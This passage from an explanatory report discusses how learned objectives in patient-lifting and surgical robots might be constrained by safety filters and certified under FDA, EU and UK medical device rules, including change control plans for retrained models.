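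Some in the industry expect a larger role for AI. In Automation World's *Autonomy Demands Safety*, David Brandt, chief technology officer of Teradyne Robotics, acknowledges that safety is deterministic while AI is probabilistic, but says the company is "looking at making AI responsible for safety with virtual fences" that the robot cannot cross. Sharif (2026), in *Rethinking robotic safety*, proposes a compromise in which AI interprets the scene and a deterministic "safety kernel" keeps the robot's behaviour predictable when the AI is wrong. Sharif founded 3Laws, a robot safety company, and so has an interest in the answer.

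The strict position, that the safety layer should contain no AI, is convincing for limits that simple sensors can check. For example, Automation World describes a safety-certified ultrasonic sensor that detects people and obstacles at any height. But a distance reading does not distinguish a patient's arm from a pillow, and a lifting robot has to hold the arm but can squash the pillow. Without AI in the safety layer, that distinction would probably be left to the uncertified controller, which uses AI anyway.

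A reasonable compromise would let AI add restrictions but never relax conventional ones. A learned detector could slow the robot when it recognises a trapped hand, for instance, but could not raise the force limit for a patient it judged sturdy. If the detector missed a hazard, the conventional limits would still apply. A false alarm would cause an unnecessary stop, which is acceptable only if stopping is safe.

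### When stopping is dangerous

Römer and colleagues' proof treats a stopped robot as safe. This makes sense for an arm bolted to a table, but not for a robot partway through lifting a patient or one that needs power to balance. According to EHS Today, a two-legged robot can weigh up to 150 pounds, and it falls wherever it is standing.

Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that engineers must define approved "exit states" in advance, so that a robot responds correctly when it loses permission to continue. If the robot is lifting a patient from a bed into a wheelchair, the right exit would depend on the stage of the lift. Before the robot takes the patient's weight, it could let go and back away. Halfway up, it would have to lower the patient back onto the bed, and just above the wheelchair, it might be safest to finish seating the patient.

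The last two exits require power, balance and careful control. Before each small movement, the filter would have to check that the robot could still complete one of them without tipping over. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* notes that a humanoid's stability can change instantly when it turns its torso, which makes it hard to write fixed rules of the form "if X happens, perform Y".

Lowering a patient involves the same trade-off between force and time as lifting one. The emergency exit would therefore need its own objective, which its designers would have to write down or learn from nurses.

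### Hazards that no force limit describes

EHS Today recounts a 2018 accident at a New Jersey warehouse in which a robot punctured a can of bear repellent. More than 50 workers needed treatment on site and 24 went to hospital. The robot was working as designed, but its safety system did not account for what it was carrying. Making that system more independent of the AI would not have helped. The article recommends a risk assessment of each site before installation, but this works only if the assessors think of the relevant hazard.

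Patient care has many hazards like this. A robot could lift two patients with the same movements and forces, helping one and displacing the other's broken hip. It could also pour boiling water, without spilling any, into a cup that holds someone's dentures.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HazardArena*, built pairs of tasks that need the same movement, where one is safe and the other hazardous, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a stovetop. They trained four robot models on demonstrations of the safe tasks only. As the models got better at those, they also carried out the hazardous versions more often, and the same problem appeared on a real arm. Nurses' recordings could have this effect too, because they would include only patients who should be lifted that way. A robot that learned to lift better from them would also get better at lifting the patient with the broken hip.

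One way to filter for such hazards is to express them as geometric constraints. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, used cameras to map and label the objects in a room, then asked a language model which combinations were dangerous. If the robot was carrying water, for example, the space above a laptop might be off limits. A control barrier function then kept the robot out of that space.

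The researchers compared the new filter with one that only prevented collisions. When a person steered the robot with a cup of water near some books, the collision filter let it break the limits 65% of the time. With the new filter, the robot broke none of them in 40 runs, but this result covers only the hazards that the language model listed. After the researchers adjusted their instructions to the model, it found 99% of the correct limits on a test set of just over 50, but four in ten of the limits it proposed were unnecessary. The filter also only discouraged tilting the cup, and a strict rule against tilting would prevent the robot from pouring at all.

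### What a filter for meaning would have to prove

A certifier would need evidence that such a filter recognises hazards reliably. Suppose one patient in 100 has an injury that makes the usual lift harmful, and the policy would use that lift anyway. To keep harmful lifts to one in 10,000, the filter has to recognise 99% of these injuries. Showing this would take about 300 test cases involving such an injury, with no misses.

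Current models fall well short of that. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) asked eleven vision-language models whether images showed a robot disturbing an object it had been told to avoid. The most accurate model overall caught 56.4% of the failures. Another caught 85.6% but raised false alarms on 64.4% of the harmless images. Qwen3-VL-32B caught 33.2%. Chen and colleagues used it as the judge in their own safety layer and found that such a layer misses the kinds of failure its judge misses.

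Tabbara and colleagues also trained a filter to follow safety rules written in plain language. Using camera images, the filter reduced the share of runs with collisions from 76% to 46% in one simulated task and from 84% to 72% in another, but success at the first task fell from 100% to 40%. They state that the filter provides no guarantees. Their collision rules covered only distance from named objects, and they note that spilling and toppling can't naturally be described by a fixed distance.

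A filter can also predict what will happen next. In *Predictive Semantic Safety* (Kim, Fradi and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model predicts events such as a fixture falling, and the method adds a safety margin based on measurements of how wrong such predictions tend to be. A simulated four-legged robot stayed safe in 99.3% of runs, compared with 43.3% for a filter that used only the current positions of obstacles. The margin covers errors in the predicted positions of specified objects, so a certifier would still have to ask which objects nobody had specified.

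*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) found in simulation that detecting danger is easier than choosing a safe alternative. Bolla's filter tested a policy's planned movement in an exact copy of the simulator. If it was unsafe, the filter tried 15 alternatives. This increased the share of safe runs by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points, depending on the policy and the tasks. Learned models were much less useful. Given a safe and an unsafe movement from the same situation, they scored the safe one higher only about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing.

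Even the exact method was fragile. On one set of tasks, a typical error of 3 millimetres in object positions removed 70% of the benefit, and a patient's hip under a blanket would be harder to locate than those objects. In over 40% of the cases where the planned movement was unsafe, none of 64 alternatives was safe, so the robot needed a separate fallback. Checking the alternatives took 5 to 8 seconds, but the robot needed a new decision every quarter of a second.

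A certifier would also have to check whether the filter is independent of the policy that controls the robot. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a filter that uses the policy's internal attention to identify the robot's target object, then stops treating that object as an obstacle. This is efficient, but if the policy targeted the wrong cup, the filter would let the robot touch it.

The broken hip can be handled more simply. No camera can see the fracture, but it should be in the patient's medical record. A clinician could enter a limit on how far the robot may bend that hip, and a conventional filter could enforce it if the robot can measure the angle. The hospital would have to make sure that the record was correct and belonged to the patient in the bed. This approach works only for hazards that someone has thought of and can express as a limit on something the robot can measure.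 The patient's protection from all other hazards still depends on what the robot learned.

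## What must a medical device maker show before a learned objective reaches patients?

Medical device regulators judge the whole robot, including choices that no safety layer restricts. The maker must show that the device is safe and works for a stated use. The amount of evidence required depends largely on the device's class and on whether a similar product is already on sale.

### The routes to market

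In a US 510(k) notification, the maker must show that its device has the same intended use as an older one, called a predicate, and that any new technology raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness. Laboratory tests are often enough to show this.

The FDA exempts ordinary powered patient lifts even from this step. The exemption does not cover devices that use a fundamentally different technology, so it probably would not cover a robot that decides how to lift. A hoist would also be a poor predicate for the robot, because a hoist has no learned objective that could be wrong.

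The more likely route is a De Novo request, in which the FDA writes "special controls", or requirements for that type of device. Later makers can then use the first device as a predicate, so the first lifting robot would influence what evidence the FDA expects for all its successors. If the special controls covered force limits but not the choice of teachers, a later maker could train a robot on hurried nurses and still meet the controls. Premarket approval is the most demanding route and usually requires clinical trials.

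SAGES (2025), an American society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, raises a related concern about surgical instruments, pointing out that regulators designed the current device classes for products with fixed functions.

The EU puts medical devices in four risk classes: I (the lowest), IIa, IIb and III. Ordinary patient hoists are in Class I, so their makers declare conformity themselves. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that drives a device is in the same class as the device. A maker could therefore argue that the lifting robot is a hoist with better software and needs no notified body. A regulator might reply that the robot also assesses the patient, and that software for medical decisions belongs in a higher class. If the maker won, no independent body would examine the learned objective before sale.

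Makers of devices in every EU risk class must evaluate clinical evidence. They can use data from an equivalent device, but the two devices must be equivalent in their software algorithms as well as their hardware, so injury records from ordinary patient hoists would be weak evidence for a robot that chooses its own movements.

### Planning software that learns from a clinic's own patients

Varian's RapidPlan radiotherapy software is the closest product to a certified learned objective. A high dose to the tumour usually means some dose to the organs around it, and RapidPlan learns from past plans how a clinic has handled this trade-off.

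1. The clinic selects past plans for one type of cancer. The software needs at least 20.

2. For each organ, the software records what share of the organ received each level of dose, and how the organ lay relative to the tumour.

3. It fits a statistical model that predicts the doses from the anatomy.

4. For a new patient, it predicts a range of achievable doses and sets goals near or below the lower end.

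5. An optimiser searches for a plan that meets the goals. Staff adjust the plan, and a doctor approves it.

For example, the model might predict that 20% to 30% of a patient's rectum will receive more than 60 gray (the unit of radiation dose). The software could then set a goal of keeping that share just under 20%.

The FDA cleared this software through the 510(k) route. The clearance covers the tool for building models, but the FDA does not review each model that a clinic builds with it. The clinic's medical physicists test each model on patients whose plans it did not learn from. This arrangement works because staff can inspect a plan before the patient receives any radiation. A nurse cannot inspect a robot's lift in advance unless the robot can show a reliable simulation of it.

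The minimum of 20 plans is not always enough. In *Sample size requirements for knowledge-based treatment planning* (2016), Boutilier, Craig and colleagues trained several kinds of model on 10 to 200 prostate cancer plans to find the smallest number that gave about the same median error as 200.

| What the model predicted | Plans needed |
|---|---|
| Weights in the objective, by logistic regression | 10 (the smallest number tested) |
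| Dose curve for the rectum | 20 |
| Dose curve for the bladder | 75 |
| Weights in the objective, by comparison with similar patients | 150 |
| Four specific dose measures, from the best similar plan | More than 200 |

The number of plans needed differed even between two organs in the same patients, so a certifier should be wary of any single minimum number of demonstrations. These figures also show how many plans a model needs to predict what the clinic would have done, but not whether the clinic's plans were good.

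In *Effect of Dosimetric Outliers on the Performance of a Commercial Knowledge-Based Planning Solution* (2016), Delaney, Tol and colleagues took a RapidPlan model built from the plans of head and neck cancer patients and replaced up to 40 of those plans with versions made without trying to protect the salivary glands. The replacements gave the glands an average of 14.9 gray more than the originals. New patients' plans hardly changed when the model contained 5 or 10 replacements, but with 20 to 40, the average dose to the glands rose by up to 3.9 gray.

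The software limited the damage by setting its goals below the predicted range, which pushed the optimiser to do better than the examples. This safeguard is useful when everyone agrees which direction is better. A lifting robot could likewise target less pressure than its teachers used, but it could not also target less time without a rule for trading pressure against time.

A doctor's approval also depends on whether it will affect a patient's treatment. In *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment of patients with prostate cancer* (2021), McIntosh, Conroy and colleagues asked doctors to compare a machine's plan with a human planner's without knowing which was which. In simulations using past patients, the doctors chose the machine's plan 83% of the time. When the chosen plan would be used for treatment, this fell to 61%, although they still rated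 86% of the machine's plans acceptable. A maker who had only asked nurses to rate videos of lifts could overestimate how often they would accept the same lifts for their own patients.

### A surgical robot taught by demonstration

The FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* (2026), a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Most surgical robots follow a surgeon's hand movements, but SRT-H, an imitation-learning system mentioned earlier, performs part of an operation itself.

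*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in automating one stage of gallbladder removal, in which the surgeon clips and cuts the duct and artery that connect the gallbladder to the body. The training data were about 17 hours of demonstrations on 34 gallbladders from dead pigs, including examples of recovering from mistakes. One network uses the camera images to choose an instruction in words, such as moving on to the next clip or correcting the position of an arm. A second network turns the instruction into movements.

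The robot completed the stage on all eight gallbladders without human intervention, although it had to correct some of its own errors. By the zero-failure formula, eight successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%. The organs were also outside the body, so the robot did not have to deal with breathing or heavy bleeding.

There appears to be no report of SRT-H operating on a living person. The appendectomy system described earlier has gone further by working in live rabbits, though a human kept part of the control. More such systems are likely. Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), an insurer's article, reports that a US government research agency will provide up to $175.3 million over five years for autonomous surgical robots, including some for treating strokes.

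SRT-H's test is easier to score than a lift would be, because surgeons broadly agree on where the clips should go and what the robot should cut. Some autonomous devices already on the market have an even clearer aim. FDA slides on autonomy cite insulin pumps that adjust the dose automatically. A doctor can read the pump's blood sugar target and check whether the patient stays near it.

### What the two FDA drafts would require

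In September 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on robotically assisted surgical devices. Kelly (2026), in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, reports that its 50 pages cover topics including control delays, the accuracy of instrument movements, software, clinical data, labelling and training. Some of this would be useful for a lifting robot, which also has to position its hands accurately and on time.

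The draft covers less than its title suggests. According to Medmarc, it applies to robots under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner and excludes autonomous ones, although the FDA says some of the advice may be relevant to them. That leaves some doubt about whether it covers a robot like SRT-H, which could choose its own movements during one stage of an operation while a surgeon supervises.

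Most comments on the draft have been about other matters. In a letter of 23 November listed by Targeted News Service, the Advanced Medical Technology Association, which represents device makers, asked for more risk-based and less prescriptive guidance. Industry and patient groups also raised questions about animal testing and simulation, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. The answers will matter to anyone training a robot from demonstrations, since simulation and animal testing are the obvious ways to test it before it touches a patient.

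The FDA discussed autonomy separately at a public workshop on 2 and 3 December. Its announcement, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026), refers to robots "designed to interact with patients", which would include a lifting robot. The agenda included benefits, risks and basic terminology, so the FDA is probably not close to setting specific requirements for autonomous robots.

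The FDA's January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is more relevant to learned behaviour. The 67-page document covers a product's whole life, according to *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025). A summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), adds that makers should explain the AI's limitations in plain labelling. The table applies some of the draft's main requests to the lifting robot.

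| What the FDA wants to know | What the lifting robot's maker could provide |
|---|---|
| Where the data came from and whom they represent | Which wards, nurses, patients and beds appear in the demonstrations |
| How the maker cleaned and labelled the data | Which recordings the maker left out, and why |
| Whether the test data are independent of the training data | Lifts from hospitals that supplied no demonstrations |
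| What the reference standard is, and how experts set it | Who decided which lifts were right, and how often they disagreed |
| How performance varies between groups | Separate results for frail, heavy and injured patients |
| How much the device automates compared with usual care | Which decisions the robot takes over from the nurse |

A maker who answered all this thoroughly would probably reveal that every demonstration came from one hurried, short-staffed ward, and an examiner could then ask for demonstrations from other places. But the draft does not require the maker to infer an objective, estimate a range of plausible ones or report regret, so a maker could follow it closely and never find out what objective the robot had learned.

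Neither draft is binding, and even final guidance would be recommendations, not law. The FDA aims to finalise both in fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

### Whose answer is the right one?

A reference standard is the best available account of the truth about each case. For software that looks for tumours, it might be a biopsy result or the agreed opinion of three radiologists. Both are evidence of whether the patient has a tumour, which is a matter of fact. There may be no comparable fact about whether a nurse should spend another 30 seconds to avoid a little pressure.

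Suppose 60% of nurses would use the gentle lift for a certain patient and 40% would use the quick one. Two nurses chosen at random would agree only 52% of the time. A robot that always used the gentle lift would agree with a random nurse 60% of the time, which is the highest score possible. If a certifier required 80% agreement, no robot or nurse could pass.

Using a panel does not solve this. If three nurses vote, the gentle lift wins about 65% of the time, so two panels would often disagree about the same patient. A maker could therefore change the reference standard by choosing different experts. The FDA's request for information about disagreement helps, because that information would show the examiner how much the standard depended on which experts were chosen.

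Averaging the experts' objectives can be misleading too. In the earlier example, the gentle lift is best for the heavier patient if w, the penalty for each newton of excess force, is above 2.67. Suppose half the nurses have a w of 2 and half have a w of 4. The average is 3, so the robot would always lift this patient gently, as the second group prefers, even though the first group would not choose that lift.

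A better test would score each lift by every reasonable expert's objective and judge it by the worst result. The gentle lift has a regret of 10 points for the nurses with a w of 2 and none for the others. The quick lift has a regret of 20 points for the nurses with a w of 4. If the hospital tolerates a regret of up to 10 points, the gentle lift passes and the quick lift fails. The certifier would have to decide which objectives count as reasonable, but not which nurses were right. An objective shaped by a staff shortage probably should not count as reasonable.

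It also helps to find out why experts disagree. If one nurse thinks a patient's hip is injured and another does not, an X-ray can settle the question. If they agree about the hip but differ over how much discomfort is acceptable, the patient seems a better authority than either nurse.

### Agreement with experts or better outcomes?

Even unanimous experts can be wrong, so a maker could instead try to show that patients do better. Researchers have tried both approaches in intensive care, where hospital records contain thousands of treatment decisions and what happened afterwards.

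Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) inferred clinicians' objectives from such records in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing in intensive care units*. In earlier work, researchers wrote rewards by hand and emphasised measures of oxygen supply. The inferred weights suggested that clinicians cared more about keeping the patient's heart and breathing rates stable.

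This could mean that the handwritten rewards were wrong, or that clinicians nearly always kept oxygen at a safe level, so the records contained few cases in which they had to give up something else for it. As with the nurse who never used excess force, skilled care can hide how much an expert values something. A machine that used the low weight as given might let oxygen fall in a situation the records did not cover.

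In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues instead used outcomes, rewarding a learning algorithm when a patient survived and penalizing it when the patient died. The algorithm learned doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs from the records of about 17,000 patients. In a second set of records, death rates were lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the algorithm's recommendations.

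That result does not prove that following the recommendations would save lives, because doctors treat sicker patients differently. An invented set of lifting records shows how misleading such a result can be.

| | Injuries with a hoist | Injuries with a slide sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Frail patients | 45 in 900 lifts (5%) | 10 in 100 lifts (10%) |
| Sturdy patients | 1 in 100 lifts (1%) | 18 in 900 lifts (2%) |
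| All patients | 46 in 1,000 lifts (4.6%) | 28 in 1,000 lifts (2.8%) |

The hoist halves the injury rate in both groups, but it looks more dangerous overall because nurses use it mostly for frail patients. A robot that learned from the overall rates in the bottom row would avoid the hoist. Researchers can correct for frailty if the records include it, but they can't correct for something a nurse noticed and never wrote down.

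Records also become less useful as a machine departs from normal practice. Suppose a doctor makes a decision every four hours for three days and agrees with the machine 80% of the time. If the decisions are independent, only 1.8% of patients will have received exactly the treatment the machine recommends. Of 17,000 patients, that leaves about 300 whose outcomes are direct evidence about the machine's strategy. Statistical models can make some use of the other patients' records, but they require further assumptions.

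A maker can also test for specific dangers. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four hazardous situations in sepsis treatment and checked how often the machine and human clinicians made dangerous choices in them. The machine made fewer in three situations, and the difference in the fourth was not statistically significant. The researchers then changed the machine's reward to discourage such choices, and its safety improved. Agreement with clinicians would have been a bad test here, because the machine would have scored lower for avoiding their mistakes.

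A randomised trial would be the most convincing evidence. If nurses injure 2% of patients and the robot would injure 1%, a trial needs about 2,300 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A maker could not responsibly start with a trial of that size. Agreement with careful nurses is a reasonable condition for starting supervised lifts with a few patients, and a low injury rate is a better condition for selling the robot widely. Injury rates would not reveal whether the robot handled people roughly or without dignity but did no lasting harm, so researchers should also ask patients in the trial how the lift felt.

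## What may change after approval when new demonstrations arrive?

Evidence about a robot applies to the version its makers tested. Hospitals that buy the lifting robot will probably want to teach it more, because their beds, patients and habits will differ from those in the original recordings. Regulators have to decide which of the resulting changes a maker can make without new approval.

### Locked and adaptive devices

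A locked device changes after release only when its maker installs a new version, while an adaptive device keeps changing as it learns in use. According to the trade publication Healthcare Dive, Jessica Paulsen, a digital health official at the FDA, said in November 2024 that the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device. It may have authorised one since then, because it lets makers propose devices that update themselves.

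Some insulin systems already adjust to each user. The iLet, which the FDA cleared in May 2023, starts with only the user's body weight. It reads a glucose sensor every few minutes, doses insulin and gradually adapts its doses to how that person responds. Paulsen evidently did not count it as adaptive AI, presumably because its rules for adjusting stay fixed.

*Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Bionic Pancreas Research Group, 2022) reports a 13-week trial in which 219 people used this system and 107 continued their usual care. Glycated haemoglobin, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the device and stayed at 7.7% without it. Severe episodes of low blood sugar were more frequent with the device (17.7 per 100 person-years, compared with 10.8), but the difference was not statistically significant.

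Each user's device ended up with different settings, so the trial tested the method of adjustment rather than any one set of doses. A maker could test a lifting robot's learning method similarly, by teaching it separately at several hospitals and measuring patient outcomes at each. But the iLet adapts only how it reaches a blood sugar target that the user or doctor sets, whereas new demonstrations could change the lifting robot's objective.

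### Getting changes authorised in advance

In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally needs a new marketing submission. A maker can avoid that submission with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which the FDA reviews together with the device. The first plans date from 2020, according to the law firm Covington's alert *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress gave the plans an explicit legal basis in 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

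Section 515C covers 510(k) notifications and premarket approvals for every type of device, according to the FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025). The FDA also accepts plans in De Novo requests, the lifting robot's most likely route. Plans are optional, and the FDA's guidance on them, reissued in August 2025, is not binding.

A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the changes, the modification protocol describes how the maker will develop and test each one, and the impact assessment evaluates their benefits and risks. The table shows what a plan for the lifting robot might contain. As before, w is the penalty in points for each newton of excess force, and the penalty for each second is one point.

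| Part of the plan | Possible content for the lifting robot |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain on demonstrations from new hospitals, keeping w between 3 and 5 |
| Protocol: data | Accept recordings only from normally staffed shifts, and log the equipment available |
| Protocol: retraining | Combine new recordings with the old ones by a fixed rule |
| Protocol: evaluation | Repeat a fixed set of lifts, with pass marks set in advance |
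| Protocol: updates | Install the new version manually, tell staff what changed, and keep the old version available |
| Impact assessment | Compare each new version with the original, and consider the combined effect of all the changes |

The description must also state whether changes will be automatic or manual, and whether they will apply to every robot or differ between sites. For automatic changes, the FDA suggests limiting how much the device can change. It also recommends listing only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify and validate, so a description such as "learn from whatever the hospital records" would be too vague.

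Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker takes each change through the following steps:

1. Check whether the plan describes the change. If it does not, go to step 4.

2. Develop and test the change by the methods in the protocol. If it misses a pass mark, or the maker departs from those methods, go to step 4.

3. Install the change and document it in the company's quality system. No new submission is necessary.

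4. Assess the change under the ordinary rules. Most changes that reach this step will need a new submission, because plans are meant only for changes that would otherwise require one.

The FDA's examples suggest what a plan can cover. One is an intensive care alarm that detects when a patient becomes unstable. Healthcare Dive reports that its maker could use a plan to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without missing more real emergencies. Teaching it to predict instability before it begins would need a new submission. Similarly, the maker of software that helps primary care providers assess skin lesions could use a plan to make it work with more types of camera, but not to offer it directly to patients. By the same logic, a plan might let the lifting robot work with a new model of bed but not let a family use it at home without a nurse.

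Collecting evidence for an update can raise a separate legal problem. Nurses can record ordinary lifts without using the robot, but trying a new version on patients may count as a clinical investigation. An official at the webinar said that whether an investigational exemption was needed would depend on the case, and that a change risky enough to need one would probably not be eligible for a plan.

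### Ten demonstrations from one hospital

Suppose the robot learned from 40 demonstrations that imply a w of 4, and one hospital then adds ten that imply a w of 1.5. Its nurses may care more about speed than the original teachers did, or they may have been in more of a hurry. If, for simplicity, the robot's new w is the average across all 50 demonstrations, it drops to 3.5. The robot still uses the gentle lift for the heavier patient in the earlier example, because that choice changes only when w falls below 2.67.

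The maker might instead customise the robot for this hospital by counting each local demonstration five times. The average then falls to 2.61, and the robot switches to the quick lift. The effect of the ten new demonstrations therefore depends on how the maker combines them with the old ones, so the plan needs to specify that rule as well as the number of demonstrations.

The switch to the quick lift does not look like a new intended use, since the robot still lifts the same kinds of patient out of the same beds, but calling it a performance update is also misleading. The FDA's guidance gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its maker may retrain it to work faster as long as its accuracy stays above a set level. In that case, everyone agrees that faster is better and that missing more cancers is worse. The lifting robot became faster by accepting more force,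 and whether that is an improvement depends on how speed is weighed against force, which is what the new demonstrations changed.

Treating the new weight as a change to the robot's specification would be more accurate. A plan could authorise a range of weights in advance, and any weight outside that range would go back to the FDA. The acceptance test must then use objectives that the maker fixed before the new demonstrations arrived. The table shows scores for both versions of the robot on the heavier patient, using reference values of w from 3 to 5.

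| | All demonstrations count equally (w = 3.5) | Local ones count five times (w = 2.61) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's choice | Gentle lift | Quick lift |
| Regret under its own new objective | 0 | 0 |
| Regret if the true w is 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Regret if the true w is 4 | 0 | 20 |
| Regret if the true w is 5 | 0 | 35 |

If the plan allows at most 10 points of regret under any reference value, the first version passes and the second fails. As with the hurried robot, a test that used each version's own objective would pass both. A real test would need many patients, including some for whom the choice between lifts is close, because a small change in the weight affects those choices first. The same test would work for a robot that copies demonstrations.

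The test should also include fixed limits on force and a check for drops. Repeating 30,000 clean lifts for every update would be slow, but the maker could reduce the work by letting updates change only which of several tested lifts the robot chooses. The evidence for each lift would then carry over, as long as the robot did not start using that lift on patients unlike those in the original tests.

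A fixed test can reject a good update. The ten demonstrations may have come from a ward where many patients struggle to breathe during a long lift, so speed matters more there. The FDA allows plans to include retraining for a particular group within the original patient population, but the maker must describe that change in advance. If the maker didn't anticipate these patients, a new submission is the right place to decide how the machine should handle them.

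### How small losses add up

Suppose a robot performs 95% of lifts correctly, and a plan lets the maker release any version that is at most 2 percentage points worse than the last. Ten updates could reduce the success rate to 75% without breaking the rule. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) analysed this problem, which drug researchers call "biocreep", in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*.

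Learned weights can drift in the same way. If each update may reduce w by up to 10%, four updates could take it from 4 to 3.6, 3.24, 2.92 and 2.62. The robot's choice of lift for the heavier patient stays the same through the first three updates, but the fourth switches it to the quick lift. Someone who compared each version only with the one before would see three seemingly harmless updates and then a sudden change.

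If a test wrongly approves 5% of bad updates and the maker proposes 20 of them, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%. Cutting the error rate to 0.25% lowers that chance to about 5%. But to support a claim of fewer than one drop in 10,000 lifts, each update would then need about 59,900 lifts without a drop instead of 29,956.

Feng and colleagues proposed two policies for controlling these errors. One limits the expected number of bad approvals over a period by giving the maker a limited allowance for error, and each test uses up some of it. The other limits the proportion of approvals that are bad and compares new versions with a benchmark that changes only when a later version proves better, so a run of slightly worse versions cannot lower the standard.

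In the simulations, performance regularly declined under simpler policies that did not control these errors. The two new policies limited the decline without blocking many useful updates. However, their guarantees assume that the patients and the data source stay the same, and a robot that learns from new hospitals would often break that assumption.

The FDA's approach provides some protection because the impact assessment compares each version with the device as it was before any planned changes. If the lifting robot's protocol does the same, ten updates can lose at most 2 points in total, rather than 20. Similarly, a maker that uses a device with a plan as its predicate in a 510(k) must compare its product with the version that existed before the planned changes.

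But the baseline can still move, because once the FDA clears a new 510(k) for the modified device, that version can also serve as a predicate. A robot that fell from 95% to 93% under its first plan could in principle become the baseline for a second plan that allowed 91%. The FDA would review the new submission and could refuse it, but it would first have to notice the decline since the original device.

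### European and British rules

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to planned changes. Under Article 43, a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". If the system keeps learning after sale, changes that its maker determined in advance and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. The Act's definition of "substantial modification" also excludes changes planned in that assessment, so a maker could argue that the exemption covers a locked robot that it retrains every few months.

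These rules may not apply to the lifting robot. An AI-based medical device is high-risk under the Act only if an independent notified body must assess it. If the maker persuaded regulators that the robot is a Class I hoist, the robot would be exempt from both that assessment and the Act's high-risk rules.

For medical devices that do qualify, the Digital Omnibus amendments postponed the high-risk rules from August 2027 to August 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed taking medical devices out of the directly applicable rules, much as the Omnibus did with machinery. Meanwhile, under the Medical Device Regulation, a notified body that has certified a device must still approve changes to it that could affect safety or performance.

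The AI Act also requires makers of high-risk systems that keep learning to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Nurses who work beside the robot every day might start to lift as it does. Their next demonstrations would then seem to confirm the robot's weights, although the nurses had picked up those habits from the robot. A plan could reduce this risk by requiring some demonstrations to come from staff who have not worked with the robot.

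In 2023, the United Kingdom's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the FDA and Health Canada jointly published five principles for change plans. Under these principles, a plan should be focused, risk-based, evidence-based and transparent, and should take the product's whole life into account. The principles are not law, and the British regulations in force at the time, which date from 2002, had no equivalent of section 515C. Since 2024, the MHRA has also run AI Airlock, a programme in which makers and regulators work through such problems with real products.

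### Testing competence and watching what happens

A plan works best when the maker can predict the changes and test their effects. In its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA asked for comments on devices that make this difficult. Generative AI produces varied outputs such as text. The paper is mainly about software that does a clinician's work, but a robot model that generates movements from images and instructions raises similar problems. It is unclear whether the FDA would put such a model in this category.

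The paper would rank risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of an error are. A robot that lifts frail patients by itself would rank high on both. Covington points out that the FDA has not said how much evidence it would expect at each level or how the levels relate to existing device classes.

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" assessment, modelled on how doctors qualify. The maker would first run standard tests on the finished device, without patients. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an analysis by Innolitics, a consultancy that sells regulatory services, lists ten areas for these tests. They include recognising danger, staying within the device's role, and pausing for human approval before irreversible actions. The lifting robot, for example, might have to wait for a nurse's permission before taking the patient's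 weight.

The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. It could use shadow deployment, in which the device runs during normal care without affecting it. The lifting robot could watch a nurse and record which lift it would have used. This would show where the robot and the nurse disagreed about the choice of lift, but not whether the robot would have dropped the patient. The maker could also test the robot on trained actors playing patients, who could say how the lift felt. The robot would need to pass tests on mannequins first.

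When there is no single correct answer, the paper suggests comparing a device with the consensus of a clinical panel or with "a median clinician in practice". Comparison with a median clinician would work well if nurses differed only in w, because a robot with the median w would always choose the lift that most of them preferred. If nurses also differ over dignity or pain, there may be no median nurse to compare the robot with.

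Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that makers are supposed to derive their pass marks from written design requirements, but that the paper does not discuss how to write them for a device with varied outputs. Lenz argues that this question should come before any discussion of risk and testing. The objection applies equally to the lifting robot, whose objective nobody has written down.

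Another question in the paper is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this trade, arguing that studies before sale test only one version and can bankrupt a company before it earns any revenue. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them in practice.

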